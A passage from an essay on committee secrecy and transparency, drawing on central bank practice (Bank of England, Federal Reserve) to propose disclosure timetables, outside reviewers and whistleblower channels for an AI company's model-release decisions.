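To restore the respect and the learning, he proposes "testimonial accountability", in which members publish statements explaining, justifying and criticising the decision. His model is the Federalist Papers, essays that defended the constitution drafted in secret in Philadelphia. Critics must be free to publish too. George Mason, who had defended the convention's secrecy, refused to sign the constitution and circulated his objections. At the AI company with the water-plant test, a statement by the chief executive alone wouldn't meet this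 condition. The head of safety would also have to be free to explain why she disagreed, and an ordinary confidentiality agreement would probably forbid that.

Members can still lie about what happened in the room, so Kogelmann's other condition is proportional representation. This gives each party seats in line with its share of the vote, so that any sizeable group has somebody present to press its case. In Philadelphia, where no enslaved people were present to object, the slave states offered no justification for slavery and said they would refuse to join the union without it.

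The six people at the AI company fail this condition, since they all work for the company and nobody represents the water plant or its customers. Kogelmann's argument, which is about elected legislators, therefore doesn't generally justify secrecy at a company. The company could add a member chosen by the water industry. The chief executive could ignore her advice, but he couldn't easily claim afterwards that nobody had raised the risk.

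Kogelmann also wants legislators to vote by secret ballot, because a lobbyist who can't check how a legislator voted has little reason to pay or threaten him. This idea is easier to apply to companies. If the advisers voted secretly on whether to recommend a release, and the company published only the count, the chief executive would find it harder to punish whoever had objected, though in so small a group he could often guess who it was from the discussion. Secret voting would also mean that nobody could hold an individual adviser responsible for a careless vote.

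### Who judges whether secrecy helps?

In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys disputes the general claim that closed doors are justified because they improve discussion. He was a political adviser during Belgium's 2010–11 negotiations to form a government. He accepts that publicity can encourage conformity, crowd-pleasing and bargaining, but argues that all of these can happen in a closed room too and that nobody can prove publicity does more harm.

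This is only partly convincing. Members of a closed committee may still want to impress their colleagues, but the students in Zurich were far more honest about their expertise in private. And a lack of proof that publicity is worse doesn't show that it is better.

Pitseys has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on measuring anything. Even if secrecy improves a discussion, the participants shouldn't be the ones to decide that it does. An AI company that says its staff argue better in private is judging its own case. Private meetings could still meet this objection if somebody else, such as a legislature, sets the terms. Pitseys himself accepts secrecy that respects impartiality.

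In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) treats secrecy and transparency as complements. He thinks private bodies as well as public ones can owe duties of transparency, and that the democratic ideals behind those duties also permit some private deliberation and dissent. Because disclosure often fails to achieve what its supporters promise, he wants adversarial checks on unjustified secrecy.

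His opening example shows the danger of deciding case by case what to disclose. In 2016, the FBI's director published records of the investigation into Hillary Clinton, citing intense public interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why the bureau hadn't published its files on the 2008 financial crisis, which had ruined millions of people. An organization that chooses what to reveal after the event can pick the cases that suit it. An AI company should therefore set its disclosure rules before it knows how a decision will turn out.

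### The Bank of England turns off the tape

The Bank of England has run a partly closed system for more than a decade. In March 2014, Andrew Tyrie, who chaired Parliament's Treasury Select Committee, asked why the bank didn't publish transcripts as the Federal Reserve did. According to LSE's *Warsh Review* (2014), his questions prompted the bank to commission a review from Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor.

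Warsh judged transparency by whether it served four aims: sound decisions, effective communication, accountability and an accurate historical record (Jones 2014, *BoE reduces MPC rate meetings in procedure shake-up*). A full transcript helps the historical record but may make the decision worse, so he recommended different rules for exploring and deciding. Ellen Meade, who had studied the Fed's transcripts with David Stasavage, explained the difference to Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*.

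| | Exploratory meeting | Decision meeting |
|---|---|---|
| What members do | Review the economy and try out half-formed judgements | Argue for a policy |
| Warsh's advice on recording | Stop recording | Record and transcribe |
| What outsiders get | A good summary in the minutes | Minutes, then a transcript after several years |

The bank accepted this advice. It also began publishing its minutes with each decision instead of two weeks later, and cut the number of rate decisions. Outsiders gained a good deal and lost little, because the bank used to delete its tapes of both meetings.

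One clear advantage of the arrangement over informal talks before a recorded meeting is that the whole committee attends, so two members can't settle the matter without the third, as the governors did in Swank and colleagues' example.

But members can also finish the argument in the closed session and use the recorded one to read out their justifications. Researchers can compare the bank's votes before and after the change, but without recordings they can't compare the exploratory discussions. So nobody can study the effect of ending the recordings as closely as economists have studied the Fed's transcripts.

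The Bank of England's *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response* records another objection, which Chris Giles of the Financial Times raised at the review's launch. He said accountability also means letting the public ask questions, whereas the bank's monetary policy work has a blanket exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Someone who suspected the minutes had left out an awkward exchange couldn't request the notes. Parliament partly fills this gap, because the bank's committee members answer to it individually. Meade pointed out that the Fed's committee answers to Congress as a body, so if the Fed copied the closed session, the check on it could be weaker.

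Warsh argues for closing the session because he thinks policymakers hedge when they are recorded, for fear of looking wrong later. In the 2023 interview that Reuters described, he said that if people thought a decision was 60–40, he would prefer them to argue "as if it were 95–5". That may produce better arguments, but it hides how sure each speaker is, which the chief executive at the water-plant meeting would need to know. Asking everyone to write down an honest estimate beforehand would avoid this.

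### Has the Fed followed?

By early December 2026, about six months after Warsh became chair, the Fed had announced no change to its transcripts. It still publishes minutes about three weeks after each meeting, as it did with *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15-16, 2026* (2026). Its task force on communications, whose three leaders include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, should deliver recommendations by the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) page. Meade expects that changing the transcripts would need at least a show of hands by the committee and consultation with Congress.

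Warsh has changed the Fed's calendar so that one of its eight meetings in 2027 will deal only with broad strategy, with no vote on interest rates and no policy statement planned. He expects two such meetings in 2028, and gives his reasons in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). This separates exploration from decision, much as the Bank of England does, but he didn't say in his statement whether the Fed would record the strategy meetings. The rules on speaking in public were also unclear. In *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule*, Cloud Y (2026) noticed that the calendar of periods when officials must avoid speeches and interviews had disappeared from the Fed's website in November.

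Some former officials worry about a committee voting less often while also explaining less. William English, who once ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, argued that a committee that meets very often can explain less because outsiders will soon learn what it thinks from its next step. "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter," he said, as quoted in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). By that reasoning, an AI company that makes only a few major release decisions a year should give outsiders a fuller account of each.

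### Six partly closed designs

| Design | What it protects | What it exposes | How insiders can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons, private discussion | Tentative ideas and names | The official case for the decision | Publish reasons that persuaded nobody |
| Unattributed minutes | Speakers' identities | The range of arguments | Soften or omit an objection |
| Published dissents | The discussion | Who disagreed, or how many, and why | Pressure dissenters beforehand, or appoint people who won't dissent |
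| Delayed transcripts | Speakers, for a time | The whole recorded meeting, eventually | Settle the matter before the recording starts |
| Closed exploration, recorded decision | Half-formed ideas | Final positions and the reasons for them | Finish the argument in the closed session |
| Cleared outside reviewer who reports publicly | Dangerous details and trade secrets | The judgement of somebody who saw the file | Choose a friendly reviewer, limit her access or edit her report |

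Published reasons are the easiest of these to provide and the easiest to fake. They become more useful if someone who has read the internal record can confirm that they match it.

Readers of unattributed minutes can learn which arguments came up but not how much each one counted. Sahm (2026), in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, had advised her readers in August to rely on the minutes, but by November she was telling them to ignore the minutes and follow John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, for the committee's view. If the AI company's minutes recorded only that "one participant doubted the figures", readers wouldn't learn that the doubter knew the test best, but including that detail would identify her.

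Published dissents need care, because publishing everyone's votes did nearly as much damage in Zurich as publishing both the votes and the discussion. A dissenting statement that a member chooses to write is less risky for her, since she needn't reveal what she said first or when she changed her mind. Naming dissenters doesn't always silence them. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Fed governor Lisa Cook, whom President Trump had tried to fire, voted for a rate rise six days before the midterm elections. We can't tell from her vote who else wanted to dissent and decided against it.

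Kogelmann may be too quick to reject delayed transcripts because Meade and Stasavage found less dissent at the Fed after 1993. Iaryczower and colleagues later estimated that publication improved the Fed committee's advice, although their result depends on strong assumptions. Meade herself told Hays that longer, prepared speeches didn't necessarily mean members had stopped debating. Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent" but had also made members prepare more.

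Until the 1970s, committees in the US Congress generally drafted bills in private, but both chambers recorded each member's final vote. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Why A Well-Functioning Legislature Requires a Balance of Sunshine and Secrecy* argues that opening those drafting sessions helped lobbyists, who watch Congress more closely than the public does, and encouraged members to propose amendments just to embarrass opponents. It also attributes some of the growth in party polarization to openness. That effect is hard to establish because much else changed in American politics over the same decades. The paper's examples also show that members got around the new rules by negotiating the tax reform of 1986 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 behind closed doors.

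A cleared reviewer, an outsider with permission to see confidential material, suits AI particularly well. She could read the requests that defeat the filter and, without revealing them, publish answers to a few fixed questions: whether the advisers objected, whether the published reasons match the record, and whether the company blacked out anything merely because it was embarrassing. There are only a few major release decisions a year, so she could examine all of them. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could do some of this work if auditors look at how companies reach decisions.

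To keep the reviewer independent, a regulator, or at least the board, should appoint her for a fixed term. The company should be allowed to remove dangerous details from her report but not to change her conclusions, and she should state publicly what it refused to show her. She could still review only what had been put in the file.

That is why each of these designs needs a whistleblower channel. If the minutes leave out the head of safety's objection, she or a colleague should be able to tell the reviewer directly, without going through the chief executive. The law should protect anyone who reports a falsified record, even if they can't show that a catastrophe is likely. The reviewer could then check the claim against the file before anything became public, which would be fairer to the accused than a leak. But with six people in a meeting, the chief executive might easily guess who had complained.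 The channel could also make people more guarded if colleagues used it to report unpopular opinions, so it should cover only false records, concealed dangers and retaliation.

### A five-year delay in a fast field

Meade explained that the Fed releases a whole year's transcripts together once five years are up, so a January meeting stays private for almost six years. On that timetable, a transcript of OpenAI's August 2026 discussions about GPT-6 Astra would come out in early 2032. OpenAI released the model four weeks after discovering that it might have reached the company's Critical threshold.

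Suppose a company uses a model for 18 months, a flaw in the model does harm at a steady rate, and the company needs two months to fix the flaw once outsiders point it out. If outsiders see the relevant argument after D months and spot the flaw immediately, they can prevent (18 − D − 2)/18 of the harm, or none if that number is negative.

| Delay before outsiders see the argument | Share of the harm they can prevent |
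|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| 3 months | 72% |
| 12 months | 22% |
| 5 years | 0% |

The company may also keep using the same reasoning after it replaces the model. If it released a new model every six months and justified each filter in the same mistaken way, it would repeat the mistake about ten times before a transcript released after five years revealed it.

A transcript published late still has some value. People who know it will be published have a reason not to falsify the minutes, because readers will eventually be able to compare the two. The transcript also lets successors learn how a bad decision happened.

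Cutting the delay to a few months would remove much of the protection for candour, and the transcript would still come out after the release. Nobody has tested how long the delay must be to keep AI staff frank. Publishing different parts of the record at different times makes more sense.

### A timetable for the water-plant release

Suppose the security engineer thinks the filter catches 99% of dangerous requests, while the head of safety fears it catches 90%. Out of 1,000 such requests, 10 would get through if the engineer is right and 100 if the head of safety is.

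Each of the six writes down an estimate before anyone speaks. They then discuss the question without recording it, though someone takes minutes. In a short recorded meeting afterwards, the five advisers give their recommendations and the chief executive explains his decision. He releases the model and promises that outside testers will test the filter again within three months.

| When | What the public gets | Who sees the rest |
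|---|---|---|
| Before release | Nothing | The board sees the full file and can stop the release. The water plant's operator learns what to secure |
| Release day | The decision and the reasons for it, including the competitor's launch; how many advisers objected, and their main objection; signed statements from any who want to publish one; the kinds of information withheld | The reviewer and the regulator receive the full file within a week |
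| After three months | The new measurement, as an overall rate; the six estimates and the minutes, without names; the reviewer's report | The reviewer and the regulator keep the names and the requests that got through |
| When the company fixes the weakness, or after a year unless the reviewer agrees to an extension | The test method and the gaps in the filter | The regulator sees anything still withheld, and the reason |
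| After three years | The transcript of the decision meeting, with names | The reviewer keeps any requests that would still work |

Customers deciding whether to rely on the model learn about the disagreement on the day of release. The individual estimates come out later because, as Prat argued, advice should stay private until the results are known. The delay can be short, since testers can measure a filter in weeks. Out of 300 attempts, about 3 should get through if the engineer is right and about 30 if the head of safety is.

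The company should also announce on release day what it will do if the measurement goes badly. It could promise to restrict the model if more than 10 of the 300 attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, this test would almost always distinguish a filter as good as the engineer believes from one as weak as the head of safety fears. The testers should come from outside the company's usual circle, so they don't share its assumptions about how attackers behave.

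The three-year delay is a judgement, since no study has found the right length. After three years, most of the six will probably have moved on to other decisions, but some systems that rely on the same reasoning may still be in use. A company with slower releases could justify a longer delay.

The chief executive could try to avoid the timetable by calling the release a minor update, so the rule should apply automatically to any model that crosses a danger threshold the company has already published. He could also ask the others over lunch to agree on their estimates. The reviewer might grow suspicious if all six wrote down 99%, but she would probably need one of them to tell her about the lunch. If the filter failed the new test and he left the model on sale anyway, the public would know he had broken his promise, but only the board or a regulator could make him keep it.
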